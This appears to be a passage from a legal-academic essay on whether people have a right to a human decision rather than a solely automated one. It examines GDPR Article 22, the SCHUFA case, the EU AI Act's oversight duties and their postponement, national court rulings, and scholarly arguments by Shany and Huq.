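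The judges Satterthwaite consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human as the final decision-maker, but they gave different reasons. Some pointed to the sensitivity and human understanding that family cases need. Others believed that only a human finding of guilt could respect a criminal defendant's dignity. A third group argued that AI cannot reason, so it cannot give a reasoned decision. This last argument is the weakest now that models can produce detailed legal reasoning, although the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. Pakistan's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2025 when it based the legitimacy of justice on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened".

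If Satterthwaite is right, a government could not give up human judges to clear a backlog, because the UN Human Rights Committee treats the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. Satterthwaite applies this even to small claims, since a modest sum can matter a great deal to someone who needs it. Some states already use or are considering automated decisions supervised by a human judge for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. Whether these arrangements respect the right depends on what the supervising judge does.

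A judge can also be formally in charge of a decision that software has shaped. An automated summary that leaves out a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, and checking every summary against the full file would cancel much of the time saved. Satterthwaite therefore warns that having a human in the loop will often not be enough to show that the judge decided independently. In China, courts use AI tools that monitor judges' decisions and encourage them to conform to the software's output, which may undermine the judges' independence.

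### Three national courts

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of AI in a case about whether a child with autism should receive treatment without having to pay certain health fees. The appeal judge had asked ChatGPT questions and included its answers in the appeal judgment. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot after reaching and justifying the decision. It also held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and it ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines. The ruling firmly supports human judges, but the Court was not dealing with a decision made by a machine alone.

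Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, heard a case about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers had to move far from home, although colleagues with lower scores got posts closer to theirs. In judgment 8472 of 2019, the court accepted that public authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion, but held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. The process must include a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result.

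The Italian judges took this principle largely from Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, so it is not an independent rule of constitutional law. The education ministry lost mainly because it could not show how the algorithm had produced the assignments, and this principle did not decide the case by itself.

France's Constitutional Council allowed more automation in decision 2018-765 DC. It upheld a law that let public authorities take some individual decisions solely by algorithm, because the law included safeguards. The authority has to tell people that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If someone asks the authority to reconsider, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The law also excludes sensitive data. In the same decision, four years before *Ligue des droits humains*, the Council held that an authority may not base such decisions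 solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

### Deciding first or hearing the appeal

The Italian principle calls for ex ante review, in which a person takes part in making the decision. The French safeguards provide only ex post review. The computer decides first, and the affected person can then ask for a human reviewer.

Article 6 of the European Convention usually requires only the later kind of review. An administrative agency does not have to be a tribunal itself if people can take its decision to one with sufficient power to examine the dispute. *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) concerned a woman who applied late for housing benefit and said she had a good reason. A review board that included councillors from the authority that would have to pay part of the benefit did not believe her, and the courts could not reconsider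 that finding. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6.

A claimant harmed by the fraud model could rely on *Tsfayo* to challenge an appeal in which nobody independent can examine whether the wage records are duplicates. If Satterthwaite is right about human judges, a person must also be available at the appeal. But neither argument gives the claimant a right to have a caseworker open the file before the payment stops.

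Human review takes the state much less time when it covers only appealed decisions. If the model stops 300 payments a night and 30 claimants appeal, ten-minute reviews take five hours instead of 50. The saving depends on the other 270 people not appealing. Some of them may be honest claimants who did not understand the letter or know how to object, and an appeal process does not protect them.

Review on request also protects only people who know that something has happened. Air passengers usually do not know that a computer has flagged them, so they cannot object before the police take an interest in them. This is a good reason for the Court of Justice to require human review first in cases about secret screening, while the French law concerns decisions that the authority announces to the person affected. The welfare claimant does receive a letter, but only after losing the rent money.

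## Duties of human oversight written into data protection and AI statutes

In the EU, the claimant can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and restricts decisions that software makes alone. It binds whoever controls the data, so a private insurer has the same duties as a welfare office. People can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. The authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

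### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to" a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Claimants can easily show such an effect. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the denial of a housing benefit as an example of a legal effect.

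The word "solely" is harder to apply, because an agency could pay an employee to click "approve" on every cancellation and then argue that a person had decided. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines are not binding and do not specify how long anyone must spend on a file.

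Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human was meaningfully involved in it. If a caseworker genuinely examined the claimant's file but missed the duplicate wages, Article 22 gives the claimant no right to a second review.

Article 22(2) then allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
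- The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make solely automated decisions must give people "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. An insurer's customer can therefore demand that a person review a decision to stop a disability payment. This review comes after the decision, and requesting it does not suspend the decision. The insurer normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

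The welfare claimant is in a weaker position, because a public agency will usually rely on a law, and Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not list them. Recital 71, which is not binding, recommends human intervention in every case. By contrast, the EU's parallel directive on police data expressly requires any law that permits automated decisions to provide at least human intervention.

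If no law authorises an agency to let software alone decide cancellations, a cancellation made that way is unlawful from the start, so the claimant doesn't need a right to review.

### Two judgments on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

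The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would be unprotected, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

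The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If the agency bought its fraud scores from a contractor and its caseworkers stopped nearly every payment with a score above the threshold, the contractor's score could itself count as the decision. The Court did not define how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score. A bank that weighs the score against an applicant's salary and savings might not rely on it enough for the score to count as the decision.

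Lawyers had disagreed about whether Article 22(1) forbids automated decisions or only lets people object to them. In the same judgment, the Court called it a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 makes an exception for decisions authorised by law, and the Court relied on Recital 71 to conclude that the "suitable measures" in such a law include at least the right to human intervention. A welfare claimant in the EU can therefore demand a human reviewer after the payment stops, even though Article 22(3) does not cover the agency.

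Human review is of limited use to people who do not know what went wrong. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company because an automated credit check had rated them a bad risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The agency could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

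The Court connected this explanation to Article 22(3), since people can hardly contest a decision whose reasons they do not know. If the welfare agency had to explain that the model put the claimant's income at twice its real level, the claimant could quickly find the duplicate wages. The credit agency also could not withhold everything as a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

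### The right to be heard in Convention 108+

Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, as amended by a 2018 protocol. Its Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having [their] views taken into consideration". The article does not mention human intervention. As in the GDPR, a law can authorise such decisions if it contains suitable safeguards.

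The explanatory report describes this as a right to put forward one's point of view and arguments "in a meaningful manner". For example, people should be able to show that their data are inaccurate or that a profile does not fit their situation. Although this report carries more weight than the one on the AI Convention, it does not settle who must consider those arguments.

An agency could try to comply by letting claimants upload payslips to a program that compares them with the wage records and restores the payment. That might be enough for duplicate wages. When someone missed an appointment because a parent was dying, it is more natural to think that only a person can take the explanation into consideration, but this is an inference, and the treaty's text does not require a human reviewer. The difference from the GDPR suggests that European governments did not regard a human reviewer as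 the only way to respect the right to be heard. The protocol had also not entered into force by January 2026, over seven years after it opened for signature.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act treats human oversight as a matter of product safety. Its duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The welfare agency's model is probably one of these. A simple program that only compares two wage records under rules written by its programmers might not count as an "AI system", in which case only the GDPR would offer protection. In insurance, the list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a model that stops disability payments might fall outside it.

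Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer, in this case the agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The Council of Europe's commentary on the AI Convention uses the same words, but with "should" where the Act has "shall".

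Even so, an agency could comply without anyone reading the claimant's file. For example, it could assign two trained employees to the nightly run to look at the error rate, check a sample of 20 of the 300 cancellations, and stop the whole run if something seems wrong. This could be good oversight of the system, but the claimant's file could be among the other 280, and neither article gives the claimant a right to have it opened. Deployers may also organise their own staff as they choose when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

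The affected person has other rights. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, a type of regulator that also deals with unsafe products. The authority can order the agency to fix its oversight, but it does not decide benefit claims.

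Remote biometric identification is the main exception, because Article 14(5) requires people to check individual results. These systems identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement is close to an ex ante right, since a false match should lead to a decision only if two people wrongly confirm it first.

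However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a deportation. Much police work still requires one human check, because other provisions forbid the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. By allowing the waiver, the legislators treated the second check as a precaution that convenience can outweigh, which would be odd if they had thought that fundamental rights required it.

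### The postponement of the oversight duties

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The package consists of two proposals that have moved at very different speeds (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), and the one on AI is already law.

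Political agreement on that proposal came on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The resulting Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the original deadline. Duties for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. The new dates also cover the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*).

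The claimant may face a further delay. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already in use had to comply only if its design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, had to comply by August 2030 even if their design did not change.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the official reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards and guidelines companies were supposed to have before the requirements took effect were not ready. That is a sensible reason to postpone product rules, but it would be a weak excuse for postponing a fundamental right, since a state cannot suspend fair trials while it waits for technical standards.

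The EU ratified the AI Convention eight days after agreeing to postpone the AI Act's human oversight duties, even though it relies on the Act to apply the Convention to private companies. The EU evidently did not believe that the Convention required those duties to apply at once. People still had some protection during the delay because Article 22 of the GDPR continued to apply.

### A human decision for platform workers

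The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 imposes a much stricter duty. It protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including those who are self-employed. Article 10 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful. If software flags a courier for possible fraud, the courier keeps the account until a person decides otherwise.

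The directive also sets unusually practical rules for human review. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, train them and give them authority to override decisions. They must also protect these employees from dismissal or punishment for using that authority. This protection addresses the kind of pressure that undermined review in the Robodebt scheme.

Article 11 adds a right to have decisions reviewed after they are made. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported, and for some decisions, including a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons. If the worker then asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, these rights apply even if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

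Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courier could instead ask a national court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for damages.

The legislators therefore knew how to require a human decision explicitly, yet they did not do so for benefits, credit or hiring in the AI Act, adopted only a few months earlier. This difference seems to reflect the politics of platform work more than a general theory of rights. One could argue that human rights demanded a stricter rule for couriers because losing an account takes away their livelihood, but losing a month's rent money can be just as serious.

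### The attempt to loosen Article 22

Since 2018, several legislators have tried to weaken rules that provide for human review. Legislators who believed that human rights law required such review would probably hesitate before removing it, or at least explain why the removal was lawful.

The second half of the Digital Omnibus would have rewritten the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft by the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws, includes the Commission's wording. Instead of a right not to be subject to automated decisions, Article 22 would have provided that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing situations. An organisation could also have claimed that an automated decision was necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision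 could be taken otherwise".

EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are nearly equivalent, since "may only if" still forbids any decision that doesn't meet the conditions. EDRi's objection to the change in the necessity test is stronger. At present, a bank with enough loan officers has to explain why it needs to let software refuse loans without human involvement. Under the proposal it would not have to, and EDRi expected automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

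The proposal would have changed little for the welfare claimant, because an agency relies on a law rather than a contract. The Commission wanted to let software decide first more often, but its proposal left paragraph 3 unchanged, so customers would have kept their right to human intervention after the decision.

National governments soon moved away from the proposal. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to omit the changes to the structure of Article 22. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission to the German parliament's lobby register from a supporter of automation, complained in April that the next draft was practically the same as the current article.

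The retreat may not have been complete. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) restored the words about a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it seems to have kept the recital explaining that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. Judges could use that recital to interpret "necessary". The Cypriot presidency left the recital unchanged in a June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), and did not include Article 22 in its list of changes that would simplify the GDPR.

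The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that governments had agreed their position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to adopt its own position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. A draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The present Article 22 remains in force until the negotiations end.

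Rights objections seem to have influenced this outcome. EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, credited policymakers with listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. The presidency partly supported that account in its June note, where it called the GDPR "a fundamental rights legislation" and warned against revising its core principles. But it also complained that nobody had carried out an impact assessment, and argued that deeper changes could create legal uncertainty for companies. It did not argue that the Charter or the European Convention forbids a looser Article 22.

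### Where legislatures went further

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU and later replaced its Article 22. In 2021, a government taskforce recommended abolishing the article. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed this, many because they considered human review an important safeguard, and the government dropped the proposal.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the general prohibition on solely automated decisions only for those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other data, organisations may let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, but they must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", but lets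 ministers specify by regulation what counts as such involvement.

Open Rights Group and other civil liberties organisations opposed the change. The minister responsible for the bill declared it compatible with the European Convention, and Parliament passed it. Under these rules, which have applied since February 2026, the welfare claimant still has no right to a caseworker before the payment stops, but can demand one afterwards. Earlier British law gave people roughly the same protection when a statute authorised an automated decision. Bank customers and job applicants lost more, because the old law restricted when a company could automate decisions about them.

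From 1978, France's data protection law prohibited administrative decisions based solely on an automated profile of someone's behaviour. Senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike down a later change that loosened this prohibition, but the Council upheld it in 2018. It accepted the removal of review before a decision, partly because decisions could be reviewed afterwards.

Brazil is the only one of these countries that removed the requirement for a human reviewer from its law. Article 20 of its 2018 data protection law gave people the right to have solely automated decisions reviewed "by a natural person". In December 2018, President Michel Temer deleted those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs approval from Congress. People could still request a review, but another program could carry it out.

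Digital rights groups campaigned for the human reviewer, and Brazil's Congress brought the requirement back in a weaker form in 2019. The national data protection authority would have set the details, taking into account the size of the organisation and how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on the official grounds that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. An attempt to override the veto narrowly failed in the Senate. The data protection law only took effect in 2020, so Brazilians were never able to use the original right.

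In the veto message, the president weighed human review against its effects on start-ups and interest rates, as governments do with ordinary regulation, but did not discuss whether human rights treaties required it. Congress returned to the issue in December 2024, when the Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review of decisions by high-risk systems.

### A fundamental right or a policy choice

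On one view, these statutes put into writing a protection that people were already owed as a fundamental right, so repealing them would not remove it. The GDPR's purpose is to protect the right to personal data protection under Article 8 of the Charter, and the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 strictly in *SCHUFA* because automated profiling creates particular risks for people's rights. The Court has also required human re-examination of police and security data, even without a specific clause to that effect.

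Article 8 of the Charter lists several parts of the right to data protection, including fair processing, access to one's data and an independent supervisor, but it does not mention a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the GDPR lets any member state authorise automated decisions by law, in any field, if that law provides safeguards. This fits better with a right to adequate safeguards than with a right to have a person decide, although it isn't proof, since states may restrict many fundamental rights by law.

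Statutory changes also suggest that human rights law does not require human review before an automated decision takes effect. France and the United Kingdom removed general restrictions on automated decisions, and the European Commission proposed relaxing the EU's. None of them treated a prior human decision as a human rights obligation, and the French change survived a constitutional challenge. A claimant who wants a caseworker to review the file before payments stop therefore depends mostly on what the legislature chooses to provide.

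Ex post review has proved more durable. France, the United Kingdom and the Commission all kept some way to reach a person after the decision. Legislators may have believed they owed people this much, but they may also have kept it because review on request costs little if few people ask for it, and because it is popular, as the British government discovered. The United Kingdom also had a commercial reason to stay close to the GDPR, because personal data flow freely from the EU only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after the British Parliament had dropped the general prohibition but kept human intervention.

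What legislatures do is also limited evidence of what human rights law requires, because they can misjudge or ignore their obligations. The Dutch government thought its law protected the girl in *X and Y* well enough, but the European Court of Human Rights held that it did not. Brazil's veto shows only that its president did not feel bound.

It would be a better test if Britain repealed the remaining right to human intervention. Welfare claimants could still appeal to a tribunal with human judges, so the government would have a reasonable defence in their case. A customer refused a loan by software would usually have no such appeal, but would also have no Convention right to a loan. The customer would have to argue that the right to private life includes a say in how a company's software uses personal data, and that only a person can make that say effective.

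## Whether a separate right to a human decision is emerging in international law

Even if no existing right entitles the welfare claimant to a human reviewer, states could recognise a new right that does. They could write it into a treaty, or it could become part of customary international law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty on the subject.

### How a new right becomes law

The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The UN's International Law Commission explained in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) that the practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, and that states have to follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. If a government offers claimants a caseworker only because voters like it, that counts as practice but doesn't show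 that the government accepts the practice as law. A state that objects while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it.

A UN resolution cannot create customary international law by itself, but it can be evidence of what states accept as law. The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment gained recognition partly through such resolutions. Well over a hundred states already protected it in some legal form when the UN Human Rights Council recognised it in October 2021. The General Assembly followed in July 2022, with 161 votes in favour and none against. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice called the right essential for the enjoyment of other human rights, but did not expressly declare it customary law.

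A regional court can also recognise a new right. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that people have a right to informational self-determination, meaning control over data about themselves, and that this right is separate from older ones but partly overlaps with them. *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, published on EJIL: Talk!, traces the concept to a decision of the German Constitutional Court in 1983, forty years earlier. The idea of a right to a human decision is older, since France restricted automated decisions in 1978, but scholars still describe it as a candidate for a new right.

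### Shany's test for new rights

The best-known case for the new right comes from Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) examines how advocates and lawmakers justified new human rights in the past. They typically made moral claims, analysed a practical problem that the right would solve, and pointed to broad political support. Shany calls these criteria "mostly descriptive". A proposed right that meets all three resembles rights that succeeded before, but that does not prove that states are already bound by it.

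The moral case for a separate right is the easiest part to establish. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* lists the concerns that lawmakers have raised about automated decisions, including arbitrariness, discrimination, a lack of accountability and the exclusion of people from decisions about their own lives. These concerns resemble the reasons for older rights such as equality and due process, so they could support a universal, inalienable right that states must protect.

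The analysis of the problem is less complete. Lawmakers cite AI's rapid spread and uncertain effects, but Shany's test also involves weighing costs against benefits. The cost of a right to human review depends heavily on whether it covers every decision or only those that people appeal.

Political support is the weakest part of the case for a separate right to a human decision. Shany conceded in 2023 that lawmakers tended not to claim that the right had broad support across nations, but he expected this to change as more countries adopted laws providing for it. He concluded that the right was "well on its way" to recognition.

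The prospects for a separate right have not improved since then. Shany's *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) reports that experts he consulted at four meetings broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that any such treaty would probably be heavily diluted. Some participants in the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI Convention told him that the drafters had considered adding a detailed list of rights but dropped the idea because agreement did not seem politically feasible. This is further evidence that governments were unwilling to create new AI rights, although it does not explain why they deleted human review in particular.

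Shany also found that most of the laws he had relied on do not look like human rights law. The GDPR protects people only if there is a connection to the EU, and it lets them consent to automated decisions. People can waive many human rights in practice, but treaties on liberty or free expression do not normally provide for waiver. Shany now recommends starting with a non-binding declaration modeled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

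### What the word "new" concedes

Shany writes that putting a right to a human decision into human rights law would create "a brand new human right". If he is correct, existing law may not contain that right. A government could quote him against a claimant who argues, as Amoroso does, that states are already obliged to provide human oversight.

He gives his reasons in *How far can you go?* (2025), which argues that courts should not stretch old treaties too far. An interpreter can look to a treaty's language, its drafters' intentions and the legitimate expectations of the states that joined it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression through "any other media", so that protection easily covers the internet. The Covenant has no similar phrase extending the right to privacy to automated decisions. Its drafters could hardly have intended to regulate how people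 interact with AI, and it is unclear whether states expect courts to regulate this for them.

Shany adds that replacing a human decision-maker with an algorithm does not fundamentally change how far the decision intrudes on private life. A welfare agency, for example, reads the same wage records either way. But the replacement does change who or what has authority over the claimant, and the right to privacy was not designed for that problem.

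Shany finds some support in *SCHUFA*, the credit-scoring case. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, connected the rules on automated decisions to the EU Charter's rights to privacy and data protection. According to Shany, the judgment did not invoke the Charter, perhaps because the judges doubted that its language extended that far. But they could decide the case under the GDPR, so their silence on the Charter is weak evidence.

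Calling the right "new" does not rule out that people already have it, because states sometimes spell out existing rights, as they did in 2006 for people with disabilities. Shany accepts that existing rights protect some of the same interests, for example where due process calls for human involvement in legal proceedings. He also points out that advocates have an incentive to exaggerate what old treaties contain, because new treaties are hard to conclude and admitting a gap could weaken claims in the meantime. This incentive justifies some suspicion of claims about existing law, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

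### Three claims and their endorsements

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms the right could take: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, or to have machines excluded entirely from certain kinds of decision.

With a right to contest, the welfare claimant can have the decision reviewed after it is made. With a right to opt out, the claimant can ask for a caseworker in advance, but this helps only if the agency explains that option before the model runs. If the law excludes machines from benefit cancellations, the agency cannot use the fraud score at all, even as advice to a caseworker.

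According to the ICML paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed a right to human decision. Together with other governments that have done so, they have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But the paper counts ethics guidelines as endorsements, and these are usually not binding.

The texts behind such endorsements vary widely in legal force. They include the African Union's Malabo Convention, a data protection treaty that entered into force in 2023, China's Personal Information Protection Law, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments. They also include two documents from 2022, the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the EU institutions' Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles.

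| Text | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention, Article 14(5) | A person "shall not be subject to" certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Binding treaty, with 15 parties when it entered into force |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | People may reject a decision with a significant impact if only an automated process made it | Binding statute |
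| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A human must make the final decision in cases with the highest impact | Binding on federal departments as internal policy, but not a statute |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | "You should be able to opt out, where appropriate" | Not binding, and since abandoned |
| EU Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles | A commitment to human oversight of important decisions affecting workers | Not binding |

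Three of the five are binding in some way. The Malabo Convention is especially useful to supporters of the right because it is a treaty from outside Europe and its article has no exception for consent. But the article covers only decisions based on data that evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. This probably includes a decision based on a fraud score, but may not include one based on a simple comparison of two wage records.

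These texts do not establish a customary right. They differ too much in content, since one forbids some automated decisions, another lets people reject them and a third sets rules for how officials run their departments. There is also little evidence that the governments acted because they thought international law required it, and France and the United Kingdom later loosened their rules. A narrower custom, under which people can reach a human after a significant decision, would have more support, but it also lacks evidence that states accept it as law.

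Even a consistent rule would be hard to apply if nobody could tell a human decision from an automated one. The ICML paper warns that decisions made jointly by people and AI will make the two even harder to distinguish. If a caseworker asks a model to summarise a claimant's file and then follows its advice, one government might call that a human decision and another might not.

### The verbs of the UN and the African Commission

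In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It "encourages" states to promote human oversight, for example through the review of automated decisions, and lists human alternatives "where appropriate and relevant", or effective redress, as other options. A state could therefore follow the resolution by compensating a claimant without providing a human reviewer.

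In September 2024 all UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they undertook to promote "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems". The Compact is not binding, and an audit of the whole system could count as oversight. The Human Rights Council was more cautious about military technology in resolution 51/22 (2022), requesting a study of the implications for human rights. The Council has recognised an environmental right by name, but these texts do not do the same for a right to a human decision. Shany suggested in 2023 that a resolution like the environmental one could speed up recognition of the right to a human decision, and two years later he still wrote that such a right "may be developed".

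The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, went further in Resolution 473 (2021). It called on states to keep AI with far-reaching consequences for people under "meaningful human control", which it described as an emerging norm that should be codified as a human rights principle. This is the clearest support from a human rights body for a general principle, and it covers much more than weapons. However, the resolution is not binding, and a norm that still needs to be codified is not yet settled law. "Control" may also mean human control of the system rather than a human decision in each case. The Commission also decided to study the subject, and scholars commented on its draft in May 2025, according to Three Generations of Digital Human Rights' *Publications*.

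### The argument from dignity

Many of the reasons for wanting a human decision are fears that software will be inaccurate, biased or impossible to question. Better software could remove those reasons, so supporters of a permanent right need a reason that would still apply if the software were perfect.

Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, offers such a reason. Someone who can decide another person's fate ranks above that person. If a machine has this power, people may feel that society ranks the machine above them. In his 2025 paper, Shany adds that an algorithm reduces a unique moral agent to a set of data and cannot feel compassion. On this view, if the agency lets a model stop the rent money, it wrongs the claimant even if the model is right.

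The hierarchy argument is less convincing when officials choose the model, set the threshold and can switch the system off, because the agency is then exercising its own power over the claimant through software. The argument is stronger when officials follow a system they do not understand and would not dare to contradict. But in that case, adding a caseworker who always follows the score would not restore anyone's dignity.

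Not everyone finds a human decision more respectful. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points to users of an automated therapy program who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suggests that welfare recipients, who often face stigma, might also prefer software. Shany accepts that some people prefer AI and that not every preference deserves to become a human right.

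An opt-out would respect both groups. Shany would let states comply through either effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person with real power to reconsider. The agency could still stop the rent money before any appeal, so the proposed right would give the claimant little more than EU law already does.

### Huq's alternative, a well-calibrated machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. The first is accuracy, but machines are sometimes more accurate than people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. It returned to human decisions under community pressure and found far fewer defective pipes.

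The second justification concerns people's interest in taking part in a decision and receiving reasons. The third is that a machine does not treat people as individuals. Huq replies that a program can use individual evidence and that human officials often rely on generalisations. He does see a difference when the state assigns blame for a past event, because seeing that something is true is better evidence than knowing how often it is true. But he notes that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, for which statistics can be good evidence.

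The last justification concerns wider effects on society, such as the power that large organisations gain from collecting data. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one at a time. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. At a minimum, this right would require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry performance standards.

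Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* also objects that individual appeals can increase errors. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and human reviewers wrongly raise marks that were correct, the overall results become less accurate. The same could happen with benefits if the people who appeal are the best letter writers rather than the people whose cases the model got wrong.

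Other scholars would go further than Huq. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in areas such as health care and transport. Shany also recognises that existing rights can favour the use of AI. If a system diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, a patient might claim access to it under the right to the highest attainable standard of health, and a rule that excluded machines from diagnosis could violate that right.

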